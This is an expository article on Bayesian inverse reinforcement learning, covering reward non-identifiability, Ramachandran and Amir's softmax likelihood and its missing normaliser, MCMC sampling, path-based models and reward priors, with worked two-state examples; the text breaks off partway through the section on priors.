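# Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Likelihood, Reward Priors and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Inference

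## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the problem before 2007

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) wants from what it does. It represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in. The method returns a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas older methods returned a single one. It dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied Bayes' rule and a sampling technique from the 1950s to the machine learning problem of inferring rewards from behaviour.

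Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control and Stuart Russell's 1998 paper on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kalman's problem was to find the objective behind the control of a linear system with quadratic costs. Russell posed the more general problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment.

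Ramachandran and Amir saw two uses for an inferred reward. In reward learning, the goal is to know the reward itself, as when a poker program estimates how an opponent values money or certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, a learner watches an expert to decide how to act. Inferring the expert's reward has advantages over copying the expert's actions. A reward function is usually a shorter description of the task, and if the environment changes, the learner can compute a new way of acting from the same reward.

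### Markov decision processes

IRL needs a model of sequential choice, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of N states, a set of k actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. Ramachandran and Amir make the reward depend only on the state and cap its absolute value at some Rmax. They leave actions out to avoid overfitting and because observed behaviour usually gives little information about the value of an action itself. A reward function is then a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space.

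A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. A second function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted return of taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′)

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′)

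A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q^π. V* and Q* are the values under an optimal policy, so the optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

For a fixed policy π, the first Bellman equation is a system of N linear equations with the solution V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The value of a fixed policy is therefore linear in the reward. Finding the optimal policy is harder, because the best action in one state depends on what the agent will do in the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy from the reward, while IRL infers R from observed actions, with the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor known.

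### An example with two states

Take an MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and move always takes it to the other state. The reward is a in state A and b in state B, and the discount factor is 0.9.

An agent in A collects a whichever action it takes, and the actions differ only in where it stands next:

Q*(A, stay) = a + γV*(A)

Q*(A, move) = a + γV*(B)

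The gap between them is γ(V*(B) − V*(A)). From either state the agent can be in either state one step later, so the best continuation is worth the same amount from both. Call that amount M. Then V*(A) = a + γM and V*(B) = b + γM, and M drops out of the difference:

Q*(A, move) − Q*(A, stay) = γ(b − a) = 0.9(b − a)

The derivation holds whether or not a and b are positive. With a = 0 and b = 1, moving is worth 9 and staying 8.1. With a = −2 and b = −1, the values are −11 and −11.9, so the gap is still 0.9. In state B, the same steps show that staying beats moving by 0.9(b − a). An observer can therefore learn something about b − a from the agent's choices in this MDP, but nothing about the level of either reward.

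### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Suppose the agent always moves out of A and always stays in B. The rewards (a, b) = (0, 1) explain this, and so do (−2, −1) and (0, 1000). So does (0, 0), because no action then earns more than any other. More generally, if every state has the same reward c, every policy earns c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal.

Observing an expert for longer does not remove the ambiguity. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch pointed out in 2021, Russell had already seen in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the point to suboptimal experts, for whom many rewards still fit even when the policy is known exactly.

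In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an exposition from 2018, gives their theorem for rewards on states. Relabel the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state, and write T₁ and T_a for the transition matrices under action 1 and under some other action a. The observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a, every component of the following vector is at least zero:

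(T₁ − T_a)(I − γT₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γT₁)⁻¹R is V^π, the value of the observed policy. Multiplying it by T₁ − T_a gives, for each state, the average value of the next state under the observed action minus the average under the alternative. The theorem thus requires that no one-step deviation lead to a higher average next-state value. The immediate reward R(s) cancels because it is the same for all actions.

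The conditions are N(k − 1) linear inequalities in R, each of which rules out the rewards on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim called the set of remaining rewards the reward optimality region and derived the matching inequalities for rewards on state-action pairs. The region always contains infinitely many reward functions, including all the constant ones.

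In the two-state example, the policy that moves out of A and stays in B has values V^π(A) = a + 9b and V^π(B) = 10b. Both inequalities reduce to b − a ≥ 0, so this policy is optimal on half of the plane. The opposite policy, which stays in A and moves out of B, is optimal on the other half. The two remaining policies, always stay and always move, are optimal only on the line a = b where the halves meet.

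Ng and Russell's description is implicit, since it tests a reward that has already been proposed. According to *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Metelli and colleagues gave an explicit description in 2021 for rewards that may depend on the action. For any choice of a value for each state and a non-negative loss for each action the expert avoids, some reward function produces exactly those values and losses and makes the expert's policy optimal. Knowing the policy alone therefore does not determine any of these numbers.

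### Choosing one reward by linear programming

Linear constraints suggest linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear objective over a region with flat sides. The constraints alone are no use as a program, since R = 0 satisfies them for every policy. Ng and Russell therefore added an objective that expresses which of the surviving rewards they preferred:

maximise Σ_s [Q^π(s, π(s)) − the highest Q^π(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

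The first part favours a wide gap between the observed action and the second-best one, on the intuition that a good explanation separates the expert's policy clearly from the alternatives. Doubling every reward doubles the gap, so the program also needs the bound |R(s)| ≤ Rmax. The second part penalises large rewards, weighted by an adjustable coefficient λ, and tends to leave only a few states with nonzero rewards. The lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) present a variant that adds up the gaps to all the other actions, which is equivalent when there are only two actions.

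In the two-state example, much of the answer comes from the objective. The gap is 0.9(b − a) in each state, so the program maximises 1.8(b − a) − λ(|a| + |b|) subject to b ≥ a. For any λ below 1.8 the solution is a = −Rmax and b = Rmax. For any λ above 1.8 it is a = b = 0, the degenerate reward that the objective was meant to avoid. The behaviour determines only the sign of b − a, while the analyst's settings determine the rest. In larger problems the solution changes less abruptly with λ, and The Gradient reproduces an example in which the estimated reward becomes simpler as λ rises. But favouring wide gaps and small rewards is still the analyst's choice, and Ng and Russell noted that other heuristics might work.

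The exact conditions also assume an expert who never makes a mistake. If the agent in the example once leaves B for A, and the observer treats that move as optimal too, then a must equal b and only constant rewards satisfy the conditions. Ng and Russell also gave versions for sampled behaviour and for large state spaces. According to Parr, the versions for large state spaces turn the constraints into soft penalties, in case no reward satisfies them all. The strength of those penalties is another setting without a probabilistic meaning.

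### From one reward to a distribution

Ramachandran and Amir argued for inferring a distribution over rewards, using a small MDP with four states as an example. From s₁, the expert's action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ and s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s₁ would explain why the policy keeps returning there, but a high reward at s₂ or s₃ would also explain the behaviour. Any rule that returns a single reward has to drop two of these explanations, and its output gives no sign that they existed.

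One can also keep every reward that fits the behaviour, without ranking them or placing a distribution over them, and research on this approach is active. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared bound on how far from optimal it is, and intersect the sets of rewards that respect those bounds. With rewards scaled to sum to one, the result is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, and adding demonstrators can only shrink it. They argue that fitting a probabilistic model by maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the agent does often, even when that is a habitual mistake. They prove that one such method can keep a constant error on data for which their own error bound is arbitrarily small. The proof concerns a point estimate from a maximum-entropy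 model and does not cover a full posterior distribution.

Using a set also has drawbacks. Someone must supply the bounds, and the polytope does not distinguish the true reward from the constant one, so Kim and colleagues have to add a step to deal with degenerate rewards. The Bayesian approach instead requires a model of how the agent errs, which lets it rank the candidate rewards by probability.

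The grading follows Bayes' rule. Write O for the demonstration, a set of observed state-action pairs. Then

Pr(R | O) = Pr(O | R) P(R) / Pr(O)

P(R) is the reward prior, the distribution over reward functions before the observer sees any behaviour. The likelihood, Pr(O | R), is the probability that an agent with reward R would have acted as this one did. Ramachandran and Amir chose a likelihood under which better actions are exponentially more probable. The left-hand side is the reward posterior. Pr(O) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. Scientists use the same method to infer physical parameters from measurements. In *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems*, Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger (2026) treat the posterior as the solution of such a problem, which contains much more information than an optimiser's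 single best fit.

To apply the rule to a small example, suppose the observer considers three candidates for (a, b): (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), each with prior probability 1/3. An agent in A moves with probability 0.7 under the first, 0.5 under the second and 0.3 under the third. The observer sees it move on three separate visits to A. The likelihoods are 0.7³ = 0.343, 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.3³ = 0.027. Dividing each by their sum, 0.495, gives posterior probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.05. The constant reward, (0, 0), still has a quarter of the probability, and its share falls with each further move. A single stay would change the probabilities but wouldn't rule out any candidate.

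Bayes' rule does not remove the ambiguity, however. The rewards (5, 6) and (0, 1) have the same b − a and therefore the same gaps between Q-values, so a likelihood that depends only on those gaps is the same for both. If both were candidates, their posterior odds would equal their prior odds after any number of observations.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The normalising constant is a sum of three terms when there are three candidate rewards, but it becomes an integral over an N-dimensional space when each of N states has its own reward. Posterior averages also require integrating over this space. Approximating these integrals on a grid with ten values per state would take 10²⁰ points for only 20 states.

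Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the grid by taking a random walk through the space of rewards. The walk visits each region, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. Averages over the visited points then approximate averages over the posterior. The basic recipe, as Hogg and Foreman-Mackey (2017), in *Data analysis recipes*, present it, fits in a few lines:

1. From the current reward R, draw a proposal R′ at random from a distribution q(R′ | R), for instance by nudging one component of R up or down.
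2. Compute the ratio of the posterior at R′ to the posterior at R.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the ratio exceeds it, move to R′. Otherwise stay at R and record R a second time.

The walk thus always accepts a more probable reward, and it accepts a less probable one some of the time. Since Pr(O) is the same number at R and at R′, it cancels from the ratio:

Pr(R′ | O) / Pr(R | O) = Pr(O | R′) P(R′) / [Pr(O | R) P(R)]

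Each step of the random walk evaluates the likelihood and the prior at only two points, so Ramachandran and Amir did not have to compute the integral that gives the normalising constant.

The procedure so far requires a symmetric proposal, meaning that a step from R to R′ is as likely to be proposed as the step back. The general Metropolis-Hastings rule multiplies the ratio by q(R | R′)/q(R′ | R) to correct for proposals that favour one direction. It then accepts the step with probability equal to the product, capped at 1. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (2013) credits this rule to Metropolis and colleagues in 1953 and to Hastings in 1970.

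We can check the rule on the three candidates above. Suppose the proposal picks each of the other two candidates with probability 1/2. From (0, 0) to (0, 1) the ratio is 0.343/0.125, about 2.7, so the walk always accepts the move. In the other direction the ratio is 0.364, so the walk accepts 36% of the time. If the walk already visits the candidates with their posterior probabilities, the probability that a step goes from (0, 1) to (0, 0) is 0.693 × 1/2 × 0.364 = 0.126, and the probability that it goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is 0.253 × 1/2 × 1, which is also 0.126. The two directions are equally likely for every other pair too, a property called detailed balance, so the visiting frequencies stay at the posterior.

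A chain that starts at an improbable reward takes time to reach more probable ones, and analysts usually discard these early steps, called the burn-in. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with a chain that starts far from all three peaks of its target and must move into the region that holds 95% of the probability. Nobody knows in advance how long the burn-in will last. *Metropolis Sampling* (2017) puts it at 14 steps in one tiny discrete example, but there the answer was available for comparison.

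Mixing describes how quickly a walk becomes independent of its earlier positions and explores the whole distribution. It depends heavily on the proposal. Small steps explore slowly, while large ones mostly land in improbable places, so the walk stays where it is. The worst case is a posterior with separate peaks and almost no probability between them. A simple sampler may explore one peak thoroughly and never find the other in any practical amount of time. Hogg and Foreman-Mackey state that, outside special cases, no test can establish that a chain has covered the full posterior. Comparing chains from different starting points can reveal a failure, but they may all miss the same peak. This matters for IRL because Ramachandran and Amir expected reward posteriors to generally have several peaks.

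Even when a chain mixes well, n steps give less information than n independent draws, because each sample resembles the one before it and is identical to it after a rejection. Hogg and Foreman-Mackey define the autocorrelation time τ as the number of steps the chain needs to produce one independent sample, so n steps hold about n/τ effective samples. Ten thousand steps with τ = 50 are equivalent to about 200 independent draws. The typical error of a posterior average is then the posterior's standard deviation divided by √200, or about 7% of it, compared with 1% for ten thousand independent draws.

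Running the chain for more steps reduces only this sampling error. Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger distinguish it from the systematic error caused by a wrong likelihood or a wrong model of the system, which sampling cannot control. If the agent does not choose in the way the likelihood assumes, a longer chain only approximates the wrong posterior more precisely.

The steps themselves can take a lot of computation. *Austerity in MCMC Land* describes problems in which evaluating the target is so slow that only a very small number of samples can be drawn. Reward inference is one of these problems, because the likelihood of a proposed reward depends on Q*, and obtaining Q* means solving the MDP for that reward. The sampler has to do this at every step, even when it rejects the proposal.

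## 2007: how likely an action is under a given reward

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed actions under every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir obtained it from the optimal Q-values. They did not specify how the expert chooses its actions, but they made two assumptions about the expert. It tries to maximise its total reward, so it does not, for example, explore by taking random actions. It also follows a stationary policy, so its choice in a state doesn't depend on the time or on anything it did or saw earlier. An agent trained by reinforcement learning meets these assumptions as long as it has stopped learning.

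Stationarity makes the likelihood a product. For a demonstration that runs through states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ with actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ,

Pr(O | R) = Pr(s₁) × Π_i Pr(a_i | s_i, R) × Π_i T(s_i, a_i, s_i+1)

The probability of the first state and the transition probabilities do not depend on the reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) show in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these terms cancel from the posterior, because they multiply the likelihood of every candidate reward by the same number. Only the action probabilities remain, one factor for each observed state-action pair.

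The assumption that the expert maximises reward determines what those factors look like. A perfect maximiser would always take the action with the highest Q*. Ramachandran and Amir reasoned that a larger Q*(s, a) should make action a more likely, and more strongly so the more the observer trusts the expert to choose well. They wrote this as

Pr((s_i, a_i) | R) = (1/Z_i) exp(β Q*(s_i, a_i))

where β is the inverse temperature, which expresses that trust, and Z_i is a normalising constant. The form comes from statistical physics, where a Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of a state from its energy and temperature. Ramachandran and Amir's stated reasons for it were modest: it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with.

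For the probabilities of the actions in a state to add up to one, the constant has to be the sum of the exponentials over all of them:

Pr(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

This function is called the softmax, and an agent that chooses by it is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. At β = 0 it picks every action equally often, and as β grows it approaches optimal choice. The odds between two actions are exp(β × the gap between their Q-values), so mistakes that lose a lot of value are much rarer than those that lose little. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) mention the softmax's connection to entropy in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Among all ways of randomising over the actions in a state, the softmax maximises the average Q* plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice.

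In the two-state example the gap between the actions is 0.9(b − a), which gives

Pr(move | A) = Pr(stay | B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9β(b − a)))

With β = 1 and rewards (0, 1), an agent in A moves with probability 0.71. The probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 assumed earlier for the three candidate rewards correspond to β ≈ 0.94.

### Partial and imperfect demonstrations

Since the likelihood is a product over state-action pairs, it depends only on how often the expert took each action in each state, and the order of the observations doesn't matter. A demonstration can therefore be partial, or even a collection of unconnected pairs, which Brown and Niekum (2017) list among the method's advantages in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Observations of several experts can be combined by multiplying their likelihoods if the experts share a reward.

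Gaps do lose some information. Suppose the agent moves from A to B, goes unobserved for one step, and is then seen in B again. It must have stayed in B, which is evidence about b − a, but a product over the recorded pairs leaves out this evidence.

The inference now also works when the agent makes mistakes. Under Ng and Russell's exact conditions, a single move from B to A forced a = b. Suppose instead that an observer sees ten choices, nine leading to B and one to A. If p is the probability of choosing B, the likelihood is p⁹(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.9, corresponding to β(b − a) = 2.44. The one mistake therefore limits the estimated difference without reducing it to zero. If all ten choices had led to B, the likelihood p¹⁰ would keep rising with b − a, and only the prior would stop the estimate from growing without limit.

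Some evidence suggests that people choose roughly in this way. Brown and Niekum cite studies in which a softmax model learned accurately from human demonstrations or predicted human actions. But Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational. Ramachandran and Amir's simulated experts didn't choose by softmax either. One was a reinforcement learner stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other maximised its reward over a limited number of steps.

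### The normalising constant depends on the reward

Ramachandran and Amir did not write out the sum in the denominator. They combined the constants Z_i into a single Z and gave the posterior as

Pr(R | O) = (1/Z′) exp(β Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i)) P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir treated Z′ as a constant that cancels from the sampler's ratio. Pr(O) does cancel, but the softmax denominators contain Q* and so change with R. The ratio between R and R′ should include them, but this formula omits them.

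In the two-state example, both actions are equally good if a = b, so an observed action gives no information about the reward. The softmax assigns it probability 1/2 whether both rewards are 0, 1 or −5. Every Q-value is 10 when a = b = 1 and 0 when a = b = 0, so under the unnormalised formula a single observation favours (1, 1) over (0, 0) by a factor of exp(10β), about 22,000 at β = 1. This happens whichever action the agent took, and each further observation multiplies the preference by the same factor.

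The unnormalised formula can also give a higher score to a reward that explains nothing than to one that explains the behaviour. Suppose the agent moves from A to B. This action has a Q-value of 9 under the reward (0, 1) and 10 under (1, 1), so the constant reward scores higher by a factor of exp(β). With the softmax at β = 1, the action has probability 0.71 under (0, 1) and 0.5 under (1, 1), so (0, 1) ranks higher.

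This problem is general. Raising the reward of any state never lowers a Q*-value, because it never lowers any policy's expected return. If every reward must lie between −Rmax and Rmax, the product of the exponentials is therefore highest when every state has reward Rmax, whatever the expert did. Under a uniform prior, this constant reward would always be the most probable.

The missing denominator does not seem to be shorthand. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler converges quickly uses β Σ Q* as the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, and they describe their experiments as sampling from the posterior in the form above. But most later work has used the full softmax, often crediting it to them, as Brown and Niekum do, and Bajgar and colleagues too. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the full softmax, averaged over uncertainty about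 Q*. Neu and Szepesvári (2012) already normalised over the actions in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, which first appeared in 2007, although they used the softmax to fit a policy and did not compute a posterior. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, write only that the likelihood is proportional to exp(βQ*), which is compatible with either version.

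The correct denominator takes almost no extra computation when there are few actions, because solving the MDP for a candidate reward already gives every action's Q-value. The denominator is then a sum of one exponential per action. It becomes hard to compute when the expert chooses among too many alternatives to list, such as all possible movements of a robot arm. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) calls such problems doubly intractable, because standard MCMC removes Pr(O) but leaves the normaliser of the human model. The paper reports that earlier methods had ignored this normaliser, estimated it by sampling, or replaced it with the reward of the best trajectory.

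In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the exponential term in the original formula an "ad hoc" choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. They wrote that a maximum-entropy argument might justify it, but the maximum-entropy method published in 2008 did not use the value function in that way. Their own model put a prior on policies given the reward, with the normalised softmax as one option. Normalising answers the part of their criticism that concerns the constant, but it does not show whether people's errors really depend on Q* in this way.

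### What the softmax reveals about the reward

Since the softmax depends only on the gaps between Q-values, it cannot detect a constant added to all rewards. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes go undetected, for rewards R(s, a, s′) that may depend on the action and the next state. Two such rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by two kinds of change:

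- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path, the term added at one step cancels against part of the next, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state. Every action in that state is affected equally. Adding a constant c is the case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. This cannot happen when the reward depends only on the current state, as it does in Ramachandran and Amir's model.

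When rewards depend only on the state, potential shaping is also restricted, because the added term must not depend on the action. The average of Φ over the next state must therefore be the same for all actions. In the two-state example, stay and move lead to different states, so Φ(A) must equal Φ(B), and adding a constant to the reward is the only change that leaves the softmax probabilities the same.

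A noisy expert can thus reveal more than a perfect one. In the example, an optimal agent's choices give only the sign of b − a. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that moves out of A 70% of the time must have b − a = 0.94, and with enough observations an observer could estimate this difference to any precision. If β is unknown, the observer can determine only the product β(b − a). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general result for any transition function, discount factor and temperature. It also finds that an optimal expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the set of optimal actions.

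This extra information depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form. If the same agent moves 70% of the time because it is distracted on three visits out of five and chooses at random on those, the 0.94 measures how distracted it is. Skalse and colleagues give a similar warning about noisy comparisons between trajectories, where only the precise structure of the noise makes it possible to recover the size of a preference.

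### Why the posterior can have several peaks

The logarithm of the softmax probability for one observation is

log Pr(a | s, R) = β Q*(s, a) − log Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Both terms involve convex functions of the reward, meaning functions whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Q* is convex because it is the maximum of the policies' values, each of which is linear in the reward. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is convex too. The log-likelihood is therefore one convex function minus another, which can curve upwards in some places and downwards in others. As a result, the posterior may have separate peaks even under a uniform or Gaussian prior, which would be impossible if the log-likelihood were concave.

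The two-state example is too simple to show this. The gap between its Q-values is linear in a and b, so the log-likelihood is concave, and it stays constant along any line where b − a is fixed.

In a slightly larger problem, the posterior does have two peaks. An agent at a fork chooses between a dead end, where every reward is zero, and a hall. From the hall it can go to either of two rooms and stay there, earning x per step in one or y per step in the other. The fork and the hall have no reward. With γ = 0.9, entering the hall is worth 0.9² × 10 × max(x, y) = 8.1 max(x, y) more than the dead end. Suppose the observer's priors for x and y are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that β = 1. After the agent enters the hall once, the posterior has one peak near (0.37, 0) and another near (0, 0.37). One room with a positive reward is enough to explain the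 choice, so the prior keeps the other room's reward near 0 at each peak.

The dip between these peaks is shallow. The best reward with x = y has about 94% of the density at the peaks, so a random walk would cross easily. Larger problems can have many more combinations of this kind, which fits Ramachandran and Amir's expectation of several peaks. Q* also has kinks where the optimal policy changes, as it does here at x = y. Neu and Szepesvári had to deal with these kinks to use gradients.

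### An agent that expects to make no more mistakes

The softmax over Q* describes an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, but Q* gives the value of each action assuming the agent chooses perfectly from the next step onwards. That assumption is false, because the same softmax governs the agent's later choices.

Consider an agent with β = 0.1 and no discounting. A safe route gives it a return of 8. A risky route leads to one more choice, where the right action gives 10 and the wrong one gives 0. The agent would choose correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, so the risky route would return 7.3 on average. An agent that allowed for its own error rate would slightly prefer the safe route and take it 52% of the time. But the risky route has a Q* of 10, so the softmax predicts that the agent will take the risky route 55% of the time.

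This can distort the inferred reward. People who know they might slip will avoid a cliff path, even if they would enjoy the view at the end. An observer using Q* will tend to conclude that they care little about the view, or that they dislike something along the path. The distortion shrinks as β grows. At β = 1, the agent in the example would make the wrong second choice about once in 22,000 attempts.

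### Probabilities for whole paths

Bajgar and colleagues point out that Bayesian IRL does not depend on a particular model of the expert. Each model simply gives a different likelihood. The best-known alternative to the softmax over Q* appeared a year after Ramachandran and Amir's paper, when Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. For deterministic transitions, their model is

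Pr(path | R) = exp(β × total reward along the path) / Z(R)

where Z(R) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. (They had no separate β, since the scale of the reward can take its place.) Their derivation began with features of the path, such as miles driven on each type of road. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages, and this gives the exponential form.

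Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference from the softmax over Q* with three equally good routes between two places. One route branches off at the start, while the other two share their first road and separate later. The path model gives each route probability 1/3. Under the action model, the two actions at the first junction are equally good, so the separate route gets probability 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/4. On the return trip, the junctions come in a different order, and the action model's probabilities change. They considered this a defect, known as label bias, in which the best policy need not be the most probable one and equally good policies can have different probabilities.

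They tested both models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, and the test set had 7,403 trips with known origins and destinations. The path model's most likely route overlapped with the actual route for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action model. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4%. The gap was wider in the average log probability of the observed paths, which was −6.85 for the path model and −7.91 for the action model. If these are natural logarithms, a typical path is almost three times as probable under the path model. The path model therefore fits better for these drivers, who may plan a whole route in advance, though the two models' most likely routes are similarly accurate. The experiment fitted a single reward for each model and did not compute posteriors.

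Counting paths is not always an advantage, however, because the right likelihood depends on which options the agent treats as separate. Suppose two of the three routes differ only in which side of a small traffic island the driver passes. The path model still predicts that two-thirds of drivers will take one of those two, but drivers who regard them as one route might well split evenly at the first junction.

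### Soft Q-values

The path model can also be written as a sequence of choices. Ziebart and colleagues computed it backwards from the end of the path, adding up the exponentials for all continuations. The same idea gives the soft Q-value, which Skalse and colleagues use to define the maximum-causal-entropy policy. For rewards on states it satisfies

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) × (1/β) log Σ_a′ exp(β Q_soft(s′, a′))

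The agent then chooses by a softmax over Q_soft instead of Q*. The equation for Q_soft differs from the one for Q* only in using the logarithm of a sum instead of the maximum over the next actions. As β grows, Q_soft approaches Q*. When two next actions are equally good, the soft version adds (log 2)/β to their common value, which gives the shared road in the three-route example its probability of 2/3.

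Soft Q-values take the agent's later randomness into account but add a bonus for it, so they don't solve the problem of the agent that expects to make no more mistakes. In the example with the safe and risky routes, the soft value of the risky route is 10 × log(e¹ + e⁰) = 13.1, which is the average return of 7.3 plus an entropy bonus of 5.8. The model now predicts that the agent will take the risky route 63% of the time, which is further from the cautious agent's 48% than the original softmax's prediction was.

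In the two-state example, Q* and soft Q-values predict the same behaviour. The agent can reach either state from both A and B, so the bonus is the same everywhere and the gap remains 0.9(b − a). Skalse and colleagues prove that the two policies leave the same ambiguity in the reward, so identifiability doesn't favour either model in general.

Soft Q-values and the 2008 path model differ when transitions are random. Ziebart and colleagues found the exact path distribution intractable in that case, so they approximated it by multiplying the exponential by the transition probabilities, assuming that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour. Their backward calculation averages exponentials over the possible next states, whereas the soft Q-value averages the values themselves. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or one worth −10, with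 β = 1 and no discounting, its average value is 0, but the logarithm of the average exponential is 9.3. The approximation thus treats the gamble almost as if the agent could choose the outcome. An observer who used it where luck matters would misjudge the agent's attitude to risk.

### Rare, large mistakes

All of these models make a large mistake exponentially unlikely, so one inexplicable action can outweigh many sensible ones and shift the inferred reward to fit it. Zheng, Liu and Ni addressed this in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014) by giving each observed action its own reliability. They had taxi data in mind, where most drivers take good routes but a few are inexperienced or make detours to raise the fare.

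Their model keeps the softmax over Q* but replaces the common β with a separate β_i for each observation:

Pr(a_i | s_i, R) = ∫ [exp(β_i Q*(s_i, a_i)) / Σ_a′ exp(β_i Q*(s_i, a′))] p(g_i) dg_i, with β_i = exp(−g_i²)

The hidden variable g_i has a Laplace prior, p(g) = (κ/2) exp(−κ|g|), with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Most β_i are therefore close to 1, but a few can be close to 0, in which case the action is random and carries almost no information about the reward.

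Suppose b − a = 10 in the two-state example, so the gap between the actions is 9. With β fixed at 1, the agent takes the worse action with probability 0.00012. With the sparse-noise model and κ = 2, the probability is about 0.03. Under this model, one such action is still evidence against this reward, but a few dozen ordinary observations can outweigh it.

Zheng and colleagues reported much higher accuracy than earlier methods on synthetic data and real vehicle routes. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the reliabilities and estimating the reward, so it returns one reward rather than a posterior, although the same likelihood could be used in a sampler. It also relies on bad actions being rare, so a mistake that most drivers make every day would look like a preference, as it would under the ordinary softmax.

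Mandyam and colleagues estimate the likelihood from other tasks in which both the behaviour and the reward are known, instead of choosing a formula for the expert's errors. They give more weight to tasks whose rewards resemble the candidate reward. Their examples include hospital records in which clinicians have written down their treatment goals. The method requires data on behaviour with a known reward, which IRL usually lacks.

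## 2007: prior distributions over rewards

Many different rewards give the same likelihood, and only the prior can make one of them more probable than another. Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors and matched each to a kind of task. In most of them the rewards of the N states are independent and follow the same distribution. They justified this by the principle of maximum entropy: an observer who knows nothing that links or distinguishes the states should not assume a link or a distinction. The prior is then a product,

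P(R) = Π_s P(R(s))

and the observer only has to choose one density for the reward r of a single state.

### Priors that treat states as independent

For an observer with no information about the rewards, they suggested the uniform prior:

P(r) = 1/(2Rmax) for −Rmax ≤ r ≤ Rmax

A uniform prior over rewards does not imply a uniform prior over behaviour. In the two-state example with β = 1 and Rmax = 10, the difference b − a is usually large, so before seeing any behaviour the observer assigns a 77% probability to the agent in A choosing one of its two actions more than 90% of the time. With Rmax = 1 that probability is zero, because b − a cannot exceed 2 in either direction and the agent chooses neither action more than 86% of the time. Choosing Rmax therefore also involves an assumption about how consistently the agent chooses the same action.

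In many real problems most states have negligible rewards. For these, Ramachandran and Amir recommended a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior:

Gaussian: P(r) = 1/(√(2π) σ) × exp(−r²/(2σ²))

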